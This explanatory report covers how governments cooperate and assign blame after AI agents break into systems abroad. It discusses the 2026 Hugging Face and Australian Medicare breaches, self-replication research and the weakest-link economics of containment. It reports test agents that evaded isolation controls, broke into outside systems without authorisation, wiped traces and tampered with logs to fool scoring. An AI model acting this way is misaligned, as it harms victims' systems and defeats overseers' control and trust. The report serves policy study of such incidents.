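# International cooperation and blame after cross-border AI agent incidents

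## What is a cross-border AI agent incident, and what does it ask of governments?

A cross-border AI agent incident occurs when an AI agent running in one country breaks into, damages or disrupts computer systems in another. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser, a command line or online accounts. A government whose hospitals or ministries suffer such an incident usually needs help from abroad, because most of the machines, records and people involved are outside its reach. Other governments may help, but the victim's government may also publicly blame one of them for causing the harm or letting it happen. It is still unclear how governments would respond if such agents spread worldwide. The evidence comes from a handful of breaches in 2026 and from older dealings between states over cybercrime, cyberattacks and hijacked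 aircraft.

### Agents, open weights and outbreaks

A chatbot returns text to its user, while an AI agent's software passes the model's output to other programs, which use it to make purchases, log in to accounts or run commands on servers. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* calls these systems "action-taking" agents and points out that the harm they do crosses borders easily because many of them work online.

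An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that runs on any computer with suitable chips. Hosting companies rent out such computers by the hour, often with a choice of country. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for the hardware its smaller models needed at one to two dollars an hour. The agent sends requests over the internet from the rented machine, as any other visitor would. If it finds a leaked password or a flaw in a website's code, it can enter a computer on another continent as easily as one next door. The victim's records may identify the source only by an address belonging to the hosting company.

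A developer's ability to stop a harmful agent depends on who holds the model's weights, the parameters set in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can cut off a customer whose agent does damage. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Air and colleagues note that a later user can remove those refusals with further training.

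A rogue agent is one that acts against or beyond what its developer and operator authorised, with no human directing the harmful act. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and a commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) objected that in one case the agents had done exactly what people told them to do. The criticism is fair as a warning against reading human motives into software, but the definition here depends only on what people had authorised. That can also be hard to establish. For example, if an agent attacks a real company because its testers set up the test wrongly, it has followed their written instructions but done something they did not intend.

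An outbreak is a population of rogue agents that copies itself onto new computers and persists without its operators' consent. This takes a combination of abilities, which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sorts into obtaining resources (for example, by renting a server or passing an identity check with a fabricated ID), obtaining a copy of the model's weights, replicating onto new machines, and persisting there. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, can already do the last two. Zhou and Freeman (2026) write in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that, unlike worms, an AI model could also figure out unfamiliar devices on its own.

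An outbreak need not be a catastrophe. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the term "loss of control" only where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts that definition to plan for the worst cases. A slow population of agents on neglected household devices might fall well short of it and still need several governments to clear it up.

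### Four kinds of incident

Agents can cause the same damage abroad through an accident at a developer, misuse by a criminal, a state operation, or a self-sustaining population of agents with no operator. The victim may not be able to tell for days which of these it faces. The four cases differ in whether anyone can stop the agents and whether that party wants to.

In a developer accident, a company loses control of agents that it is running itself, typically in a test. It still controls the hardware and has every reason to stop them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a clear example. In July 2026, agents under test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI began stopping the test runs, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, and told Hugging Face where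 the attack had come from. A foreign government dealing with such an accident mainly needs early notice and a truthful account.

An agent that a criminal sends to steal or extort is a tool rather than a rogue agent, because the criminal is directing the harm. The response is police work, which means finding the person, seizing the servers, obtaining evidence from other countries and bringing a case. But an arrest may not end the incident if the software copies itself. Air and colleagues think there are fewer obstacles to people deliberately releasing self-copying agents than to a rogue agent spreading on its own, since a rogue agent would first have to obtain its own weights and find hardware to run them.

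State operations also have a human director, but foreign police cannot realistically arrest that person, who may control much of the evidence. Asking that government for assistance would warn the attacker. The victim can harden its systems, negotiate, or name the state and punish it, but naming and punishing the wrong state would be a serious mistake.

With a self-sustaining population of AI agents, governments have nobody to call, arrest or deter. Air and colleagues write that such a population would have "no single off switch", and defenders would have to find and disable every copy in every country. Gruetzemacher adds that copies may lie dormant on scattered devices and start again once the emergency measures end. Stopping the spread therefore may not remove the threat.

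Gruetzemacher's scheme divides incidents that people can still bring under control into two types. It recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidental loss of control, and deliberate escalation for adversarial loss of control, where an AI system works against its controllers. The Hugging Face breach fits neither type well, because the agents were trying to pass a test but worked around one defence after another to do it. For governments, it is probably more useful to classify incidents by whether there is a responsible party who will respond when contacted.

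### One incident in five countries

Suppose a company in South Korea publishes an open-weight model. A programmer in Brazil retrains it so that it no longer refuses risky requests, and posts the altered version online. A small marketing firm in Poland downloads that version, runs it as an agent on a server rented from a hosting company in Singapore, and tells it to compile a list of hospital suppliers. The agent comes to a login page at a Canadian hospital, finds a leaked staff password and logs in, although nobody told it to break in and nobody is monitoring it. While copying records, it knocks out the appointment system.

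| Party | Country | What it can tell investigators | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | South Korea | How it trained and tested the original model | Nothing that others have already downloaded |
| Modifier | Brazil | Which safeguards the retraining removed | New downloads from its own page |
| Deployer | Poland | The instructions it gave, and any log of the agent's steps | The agent, while the firm still controls the server |
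| Hosting company | Singapore | Who paid for the server, and where its traffic went | The server itself |
| Victim | Canada | How the agent got in and what it touched | The leaked password and access to its own network |

The Canadian police start with an address in Singapore. The hosting company can switch off the machine but may not know what was running on it. The Polish firm knows what it asked for but may not know that anything went wrong. South Korea cannot shut down the model, even if Canada asks and it is willing. If the agent has copied itself to a second server it rented elsewhere, switching off the first does little to stop it, and the incident has begun to turn into an outbreak.

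Each party can also blame someone else. The developer can blame the programmer who removed the safeguards, the programmer can blame the firm that left the agent unsupervised, and all of them can point to the hospital's password. None of the five governments has done anything, but people in Canada will still ask which country attacked the hospital. International law gives them no ready answer. *Governing AI Agents Globally* observes that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, and that an agent's conduct may not be foreseeable.

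### Containment, evidence and accountability

Governments in the position of these five have to contain the agents, preserve and share the evidence, and settle who is accountable for the harm.

Containment means stopping the running copies of an agent and closing the holes through which they spread, and it has to happen within hours. In experiments by Air and colleagues, an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to set up each new copy of a model. Organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure they cite from the security firm Mandiant. The victim's government therefore has to reach hosting companies abroad quickly, and it may not know whom to call. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes the response after xAI's chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real people without their consent in December 2025. Malaysia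 and Indonesia banned it, French authorities raided an office in Paris, Britain opened an investigation, and xAI blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. The essay blames this uneven response on the lack of any fast channel between governments for AI harms outside existing categories such as cybercrime. Rogue agents scattered over many hosts would be harder to deal with than Grok, which was not a rogue agent and was run by one company that could have switched the feature off everywhere.

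Preserving evidence is a separate job because evidence disappears. The agents themselves may destroy it. Fortune reported that agents the AI Security Institute was testing created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the traces. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) recounts that agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs to help fool the test's scoring. Defenders destroy evidence too. Early in July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt a software service that its agents had been abusing. This cleared the improvised message board the agents were using to share discoveries, before those in charge of the response knew it existed. A hosting company also destroys evidence if it wipes an infected server before foreign police ask for the disk. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI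 models, has urged companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth.

Accountability covers compensation, prosecution, sanctions and, between states, deciding whether one broke its obligations. It can take years, and it can obstruct the two more urgent jobs. The party that knows most about an incident is often the one at fault, and any fact it shares may later support a claim against it. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to advise silence until they know how large that claim might be. Similarly, a government that reports thousands of machines on its territory running rogue agents helps its neighbours clean up, but also gives them grounds to say it neglected due diligence. This is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from its territory, though its application to cyberspace is disputed.

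The breaches of 2026 are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that OpenAI's agents also got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the company angered officials by taking months to disclose it. When OpenAI published its findings on Hugging Face, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* what the company had still not disclosed. Fear of liability is one explanation, and slow procedure is another. Governments can also be slow, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra.

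The prospect of having to answer for harm can also speed up the other two jobs. A hosting company that faces no penalty for ignoring foreign warnings has little reason to keep staff on duty at night to handle them. A legislature can encourage candour by setting lighter penalties for a firm that reports within a day and heavy ones for a firm that deletes its logs. An early admission also keeps suspicion from settling on the wrong country. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July. In between, outsiders knew there had been a serious break-in but not who was responsible. If the two companies had been in rival states, those five days would have been long enough for an accusation. The order of events probably matters a great deal. If the parties can exchange what they need to stop the agents without conceding fault, the dispute over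 compensation can wait until the agents are gone.

### What had happened by December 2026

By December 2026 agents had carried out several of the steps that an outbreak would need, but nobody had publicly reported an outbreak. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) says that agents had already broken out of test environments and into other people's systems, but treats full escape as still hypothetical. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had breaches as well as OpenAI. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked into three organisations, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test and said, in a statement carried by Common Dreams, that Claude had not copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape in any of these cases. In experiments, agents had copied themselves from machine to machine when instructed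 to. Air and colleagues gave an open-weight model one prompt, and it spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. However, the researchers had given each target an easy flaw and no defences, and had told the agent where to look. In October Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, reported that small models could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when stringing them together. They judged that such models might be only months from spreading across cheap household devices, with a doubling time of days. Anthropic's advice was to harden systems against such replicators and also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

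## How did governments respond when AI agents broke into foreign systems in 2026?

The breaches of 2026 were far smaller than an outbreak, but they show how governments responded to real break-ins by AI agents. Two are documented in detail. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and for about a week nobody knew whose agents they were. In September Australia learned that another OpenAI agent had broken into a government website three months earlier. The Australian government was angry, and it blamed the company rather than the United States. Whether a government would do the same after a more damaging incident depends on Australia's reasons, which are only partly documented.

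### An intruder without a known owner

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the production systems that serve Hugging Face's customers between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services use. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage to anyone who downloaded an altered file.

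Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that the software had carried out tens of thousands of actions, working from many temporary computing environments.

Hugging Face could not tell whose system had broken into its own. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's guess that the agents ran on either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model with no restrictions. In fact, they ran on OpenAI's own models, in a test of hacking ability for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals. Hugging Face had good technical staff, fresh logs and an AI model to help read them (a Chinese one, because the American commercial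 models it tried first had refused to handle the attack code), but it was looking for an attacker and did not suspect a laboratory accident. A government with the same logs could easily have made the same mistake, and would probably have included foreign states among its suspects.

OpenAI made the identification. By its own account, it noticed suspicious activity inside its network on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day about credentials that needed replacing. Later on 20 July, it concluded that its agents were probably behind the break-in and told Hugging Face. It went public the day after. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI "waited" until five days after Hugging Face's announcement. If OpenAI's dates are right, it had known of the connection for only about one of those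 days.

OpenAI concedes, though, that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about its agents' activity inside the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders took offline the software service that the agents had been abusing. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began the series of break-ins that ended at Hugging Face.

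Governments played almost no visible part. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, and the FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Police may have been making progress in private, but no government told the public who was responsible before OpenAI did. The year's best-known agent breach is also a weak test of relations between states, because it mostly involved two American companies. Hugging Face has French founders but is headquartered in New York.

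### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did involve a foreign government. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national health statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

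The agent did fairly little with this access. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The company had found no sign that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Australian Prime Minister Albanese later said much the same about personal details. The first account of what the agent left alone came from OpenAI itself, and the government has not publicly contradicted it.

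On 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. The table below is based on Information Age's chronology of these documents, with the announcement and the apology added. News reports disagree about the date of the breach, apparently because of time zones. The AI Incident Database gives 18 June, but the agent got in at around four or five in the morning on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

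| Date in Canberra | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | 84 |
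| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September | Albanese announces it | 96 |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises | 102 |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach about three months after it happened, and most of the delay came before Australia could have done anything about it. OpenAI itself did not know about the breach for roughly the first 54 days. It discovered it only because the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review billions of old training and test runs. Services Australia had noticed nothing, so without that incident the Australian government might still not know.

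The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate, Smalley and Greig report. But the email it eventually sent had only five paragraphs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a tracking site's summary of Guardian and Reuters reports. In it, OpenAI offered to provide a briefing and supporting evidence later. OpenAI could have sent an email of that length in August.

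The last nine days of the delay occurred within the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed the address where outsiders report flaws in the agency's websites, describing the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff confirmed the flaw, began to fix it, and told the agency's technology executives about a potential vulnerability, which was a sensible response to an ordinary tip-off. But the email also stated that an OpenAI model had already used the flaw to get into the server, which made it a notice of an intrusion by a foreign company's software. The officials responsible for such intrusions were not told for more than a week. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

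None of this seems to have made the damage worse, since the agent had left the server and was not spreading. The same delay would matter far more with a self-copying agent, because a population that doubled every week would grow more than 3,000-fold in the 83 days between the breach and the email.

### Australia's quarrel with OpenAI

When Albanese announced the breach, he called it "obviously unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had told the government very late and only through a generic inbox. He later said he had raised the matter with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

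OpenAI quickly admitted fault, saying in its apology of 29 September that it should have told the government in mid-August, when it first learned of the suspected breaches, and should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for a complete account. It had since cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, and it said its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Australia and apologised to members of parliament. He appeared with Anthropic before the parliamentary committee on AI.

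Albanese rebuked OpenAI while also asking other countries for help. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that he called for global safeguards within days of the announcement. According to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026), he repeated the call after news that OpenAI's agents had also targeted American government websites, which he treated as further proof that the technology needed common standards. Blame and cooperation did not conflict here because Australia blamed a company and sought cooperation from governments. If Albanese had accused the US government of negligence, he would have found it harder to ask for its help writing global rules that same week.

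The government had also commissioned an inquiry in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran it with the country's cyber security and AI safety bodies and Services Australia. Services Australia, whose staff had taken a day and a half to open the email, therefore helped to judge how the government had handled the incident. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the rest. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The full text has since appeared as *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

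The review finds that OpenAI has been constructive since it first disclosed the breach, but that the timing and method of that disclosure were inadequate. It also finds that Australia's well-tested procedures for malicious hacking were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials weren't sure whether the incident was new in any important way, so nobody considered early on what it meant for policy, regulation or strategy across government. The review recommends that technical agencies share information faster with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who coordinates the government's response to major incidents. It predicts more cases and says the incident matters more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for its immediate effects.

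Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the review more positively. He said it made clear that the country already had really good protections and that its agencies were among the best in the world, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That may be true, but an agent had got into a government server without a password, and the agency that ran the server did not find out until the agent's developer contacted it. Pearlman's article describes the breach as exposing a series of gaps in Australia's own defences.

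Several of the recommendations deal directly with the delay:

- The government should consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time, including misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents.
- It should explore ways to make prompt reporting easier, for example by protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses. Australia already has "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company gives them about a cyber incident, and the review suggests something similar for AI.
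- It should consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, or a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.

The first two would weaken a company's incentive to keep quiet. The third could strengthen that incentive if the government adopts it without the second. Apparently for this reason, the review calls for "collaboration and accountability" to work together. How well they do will depend on the wording of a law the government plans to introduce in 2027. A new regulator would be able to impose large penalties on companies that fail to notify the government quickly or refuse independent checks of their models.

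A reporting deadline would have helped less in the Medicare case than the political argument suggests. It could have removed most of the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the breach and said nothing. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened the preceding 54 days, when OpenAI had no record of the breach and so could not have reported it. An Australian deadline works on a company like OpenAI because it has customers and a reputation to protect in Australia. It is less likely to work on someone who runs an open-weight model from a rented server, who has neither and may never learn that the agent broke into anything.

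Australia also has limited power over OpenAI, because the models, the logs and most of the staff who understand them are in the United States. PM&C's first two recommendations therefore call for closer ties with AI companies through joint technical work and staff secondments, and for encouraging the companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly to "maximise leverage" over them. This plan is realistic for a middle-sized country, but it means Australia's main source of information in the next incident will be the company that caused it.

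Some Australians wanted a tougher response. Several AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted, and the researcher Toby Walsh argued that fines were useless against such rich companies and that their leaders should be criminally liable. Tony Burke, the minister responsible for cyber security, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". However, OpenAI will face no criminal penalties over the Medicare portal, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. When reporters asked whether this was because the company had broken no law, Albanese did not answer directly.

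### Other victims and other governments

The Medicare portal was one of several Australian systems that OpenAI's agents had reached. Smalley and Greig name two more, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. OpenAI used its own criterion to decide what to tell the Australian government, and judged that a fourth incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, was not serious enough to disclose because the agent's behaviour there "seemed consistent with public access". OpenAI may well have been right, but the tabled documents record that its agent had been trying to get non-public data.

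The targets also included American public bodies. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website. They also copied data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The data was public, but nobody at OpenAI had authorised the agents to take it. Agents had also used a German wiki. Anthropic has not named the three organisations its models broke into, so outsiders cannot say which governments, if any, should have responded.

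U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible, as the Australian government did. The American government had its own reasons to blame the managers. Its agencies were among the targets, so it could speak as an injured party, and blaming the managers drew attention away from whether it should have supervised them more closely.

China was less restrained, while Britain mostly watched. China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, and state media used the cases to criticise AI safeguards. Beijing risked little by doing so. No Chinese institution is publicly known to have been a victim, so China didn't need help from OpenAI or Washington to repair damaged systems.

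### Why nobody held the United States responsible

No government is publicly known to have held the United States responsible, as a state, for any of these breaches. China came closest when it criticised US safeguards, but that falls short of accusing the US government of a wrongful act. Several factors could explain this restraint, and most of them were present in 2026.

One possible explanation for why Australia blamed OpenAI rather than a foreign government is that the harm was small. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor. Nobody lost medical care or money, and the agent is not known to have taken personal records. It would have been strange to open a dispute with a major power over a test file on a statistics server. But small harm better explains why a reaction is mild than why it is directed at a company, and Australia's reaction to OpenAI was not especially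 mild. Even though the breach was minor, the government publicly rebuked the company, accepted a proposal to consider a new criminal offence and promised a regulator that could impose large penalties.

Another is Australia's alliance with the United States, which it depends on for defence and shares intelligence with. Allies usually complain to each other in private. Australia does name other states publicly, however. In late October, about a month after the Medicare announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, said that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies. The agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

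The comparison fits the alliance explanation, since all three countries are rivals of Australia's ally, but it doesn't settle much. The directorate also linked the hackers to those states, whereas nobody has suggested that the American government told an AI agent to look up Australian medical spending. A government that blames states only for what their own hackers do would therefore have behaved the same way. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a Chinese laboratory's agent accidentally broke into the Medicare portal, or an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry's systems. Neither is publicly known to have happened. If the email of 10 September had come from a company in Beijing, Australian officials would probably have been slower to believe that the incident was an accident, and they would have had no easy way to check.

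The developer's behaviour seems to me the better explanation of where the blame went.

OpenAI identified itself, described what its agent had done, apologised and sent an executive to face parliament. Albanese could telephone its chief executive, and newspapers could name the company in their headlines. Since the culprit had admitted the facts, accusing Washington would have added little and done considerable diplomatic damage. It would also have been awkward, because the obvious charge was that the United States had failed to regulate its AI companies, and Australia had no dedicated AI safety law of its own.

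No government accused another during the week when nobody knew who had attacked Hugging Face, even though there was no developer to blame yet. That silence is not a good test of this explanation, because we would expect it under any of the explanations. Governments have usually taken months to name the source of a cyberattack, and the victim was a private company in a country whose own police were investigating.

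A developer's admission of responsibility is also the condition least likely to be met in an outbreak. OpenAI could trace the Medicare breach because it had run the agent on its own machines and kept the logs for months afterwards. When agents have copied themselves across rented servers in a dozen countries, there may be no such logs, and no company may recognise the agents as its own. Officials like those at Services Australia would then have only the traces on their own server, if they noticed them, and a list of suspects based on past attacks.

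## Why does containment depend on the least able country?

Once agents have copied themselves onto computers in dozens of countries, copies left running in one country can reinfect the others, so containment depends heavily on the country that removes them most slowly. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1980s, and their work helps explain why governments might cooperate on a clean-up and why they might fail.

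### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it, such as clean air. The usual worry is that people will free ride, leaving the work to others, so that too little gets done. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that the severity of this problem depends on how the contributions combine. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n countries, and X is the protection they all receive.

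| Rule | Formula | Example in an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Reducing the total computing power the agents hold |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Leaving the agents no country to spread from |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Finding the flaw the agents exploit and writing a patch |

If three countries make efforts of 9, 6 and 1, the sum is 16, the weakest link is 1 and the best shot is 9. Under the weakest-link rule, the first two countries could double their efforts and the result would still be 1. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* retells Hirshleifer's example of an island whose residents each build a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

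Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a weakest-link good much less than an ordinary one, and underprovide a best-shot good more than an ordinary one. A resident who skimps on his part of the dyke floods his own house too, so he cannot rely on his neighbours' work instead. With a best-shot good, everyone can wait for somebody else to produce it. Hirshleifer used the same reasoning to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters, when the community's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

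Todd Sandler, Scott Barrett and other economists later applied the scheme to problems between states. They also use a milder version, the weaker link, in which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help. Clearing self-copying agents probably falls between the two versions.

### Forty-nine strong countries and one weak one

Suppose that 50 countries each have 1,000 copies of a rogue agent. The number of copies grows by 10% a day and so doubles in about a week, which is in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate of a doubling time of days. Each day, 49 of the countries remove 30% of the copies they had at the start of the day, and the other removes only 5%.

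In the strong countries, the number of copies changes each day by a factor of 1 + 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.80, so it halves in about three days. In the weak country, the daily factor is 1 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 1.05, so the number doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.05 ≈ 14 days.

Suppose agents also cross borders, and that for every 100 copies in the weak country, one extra copy a day appears somewhere in the other 49 countries. For simplicity, the table leaves out copies that spread the other way.

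| Day | Weak country | Other 49 combined | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |
| 20 | 2,653 | 671 | 3,324 |
| 40 | 7,040 | 288 | 7,328 |
| 60 | 18,679 | 747 | 19,426 |
| 80 | 49,561 | 1,982 | 51,544 |

The world total of copies is higher on day 80 than at the start, even though it is down by 93% on day 20. A minister looking at the day 20 total might well announce that the outbreak was nearly over.

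The strong countries never get rid of the agents. If they hold S copies in total and the weak country holds W, the strong countries will hold 0.80S + 0.01W the next day. W grows by 5% a day, so after a few weeks S settles at 0.01 / (1.05 − 0.80) = 4% of W. From then on S also grows by 5% a day, even though each strong country still removes 30% of its copies daily.

If the 49 doubled their removal rate to 60%, S would fall to about 1.8% of W, which is a real gain for them. But the world total on day 80 would be only about 2% lower and still growing by 5% a day. If the weak country instead raised its rate from 5% to 11%, the number of copies would eventually fall everywhere by 1% a day. This model follows Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, since its long-run growth rate is 0.10 − min(r₁, …, r₅₀), where each r is one country's removal rate.

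The model leaves out some things that would help the defenders. A real population would eventually run short of computers it could break into, so the weak country's total would level off. New copies would then reach the strong countries at a steady rate instead of a growing one. The strong countries could also patch their machines to keep arriving copies out.

### Why willing countries may still fail

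In a weakest-link game, each player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others. Doing less lowers the player's own protection, and doing more is wasted effort. A player should therefore make a full effort if all the others do, but almost none if even one of them is doing almost nothing, so the main danger is doubt about what the others will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, which people often use to describe international cooperation, each player instead does better by holding back whatever the others do.

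Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested how people handle that doubt in experiments with students at Texas A&M University, published in 1990. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes their design. In each round every player secretly chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars:

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

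Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. The players could not talk to each other, and after each round they learned only the lowest effort in their group.

| Group | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | 10 cents | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The same people, next | Nothing | 84% chose the highest effort at once, 96% by round five |
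| The same people, cost restored | 10 cents | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 10 cents | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | 10 cents | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |

Nearly everyone chose 7 when effort was free, so the players evidently understood the game. Crawford attributes the collapse of the large groups to uncertainty about what the other players would choose. This uncertainty grows quickly with group size. If you are 95% sure that each other player will choose 7, and expect any who don't to choose 1, then with one partner, choosing 7 earns you $1.24 on average, compared with a guaranteed $0.70 for choosing 1. In a group of 16, the chance that all 15 others choose 7 is only 46%, and your average falls to about $0.66. Choosing 1 is now better, even though you are still 95% sure of each player.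 With 49 others, the chance that they all choose 7 is 8%.

Governments are in a better position than these students because they can talk, publish figures and inspect each other's work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had their subjects move in sequence. Free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot, as the theory predicts. A player who can see that another has already made an effort risks much less by matching it. The equivalent for governments would be a few large states starting the clean-up and publishing their removal rates.

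Agreeing on the terms early may also help. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that, for weaker-link goods, states can set up arrangements that enforce themselves and leave everyone better off. It models two routes to this, one through leadership and one through a "veil of uncertainty", where states settle the rules before they know how the rules will affect them. A government that can't tell whether its own country will be the weak one has good reason to support generous help for whichever country is, but it loses that reason once an outbreak starts.

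The paper's basic model and the Texas experiments treated all players as identical, though, and real countries differ in both ability and incentive. Some could not remove 30% of the copies a day even if they wanted to, because they lack the staff, the legal powers or the contacts at hosting companies. Others may have too little at stake. The experiment paid players 20 cents for each step the group rose and charged them 10, but a poor country with few computers might gain less from containment than its share of the work costs. Reassurance about its neighbours would not change that, so somebody would have to pay it to take part.

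### Conficker and the registries

The Conficker worm tested much of this in practice. It began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. About 30% of Windows machines still lacked the patch in January. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, gives estimates ranging from five million to 15 million infected computers.

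To receive new instructions, infected machines each day calculated the same list of 250 random-looking web addresses and tried to contact them. The worm's author could calculate the list too and needed to register only one address to put new software there, so defenders had to block all 250 every day. Researchers worked out the formula behind the lists, and in early 2009 Microsoft, security firms, academics and ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, formed a working group to take the addresses first.

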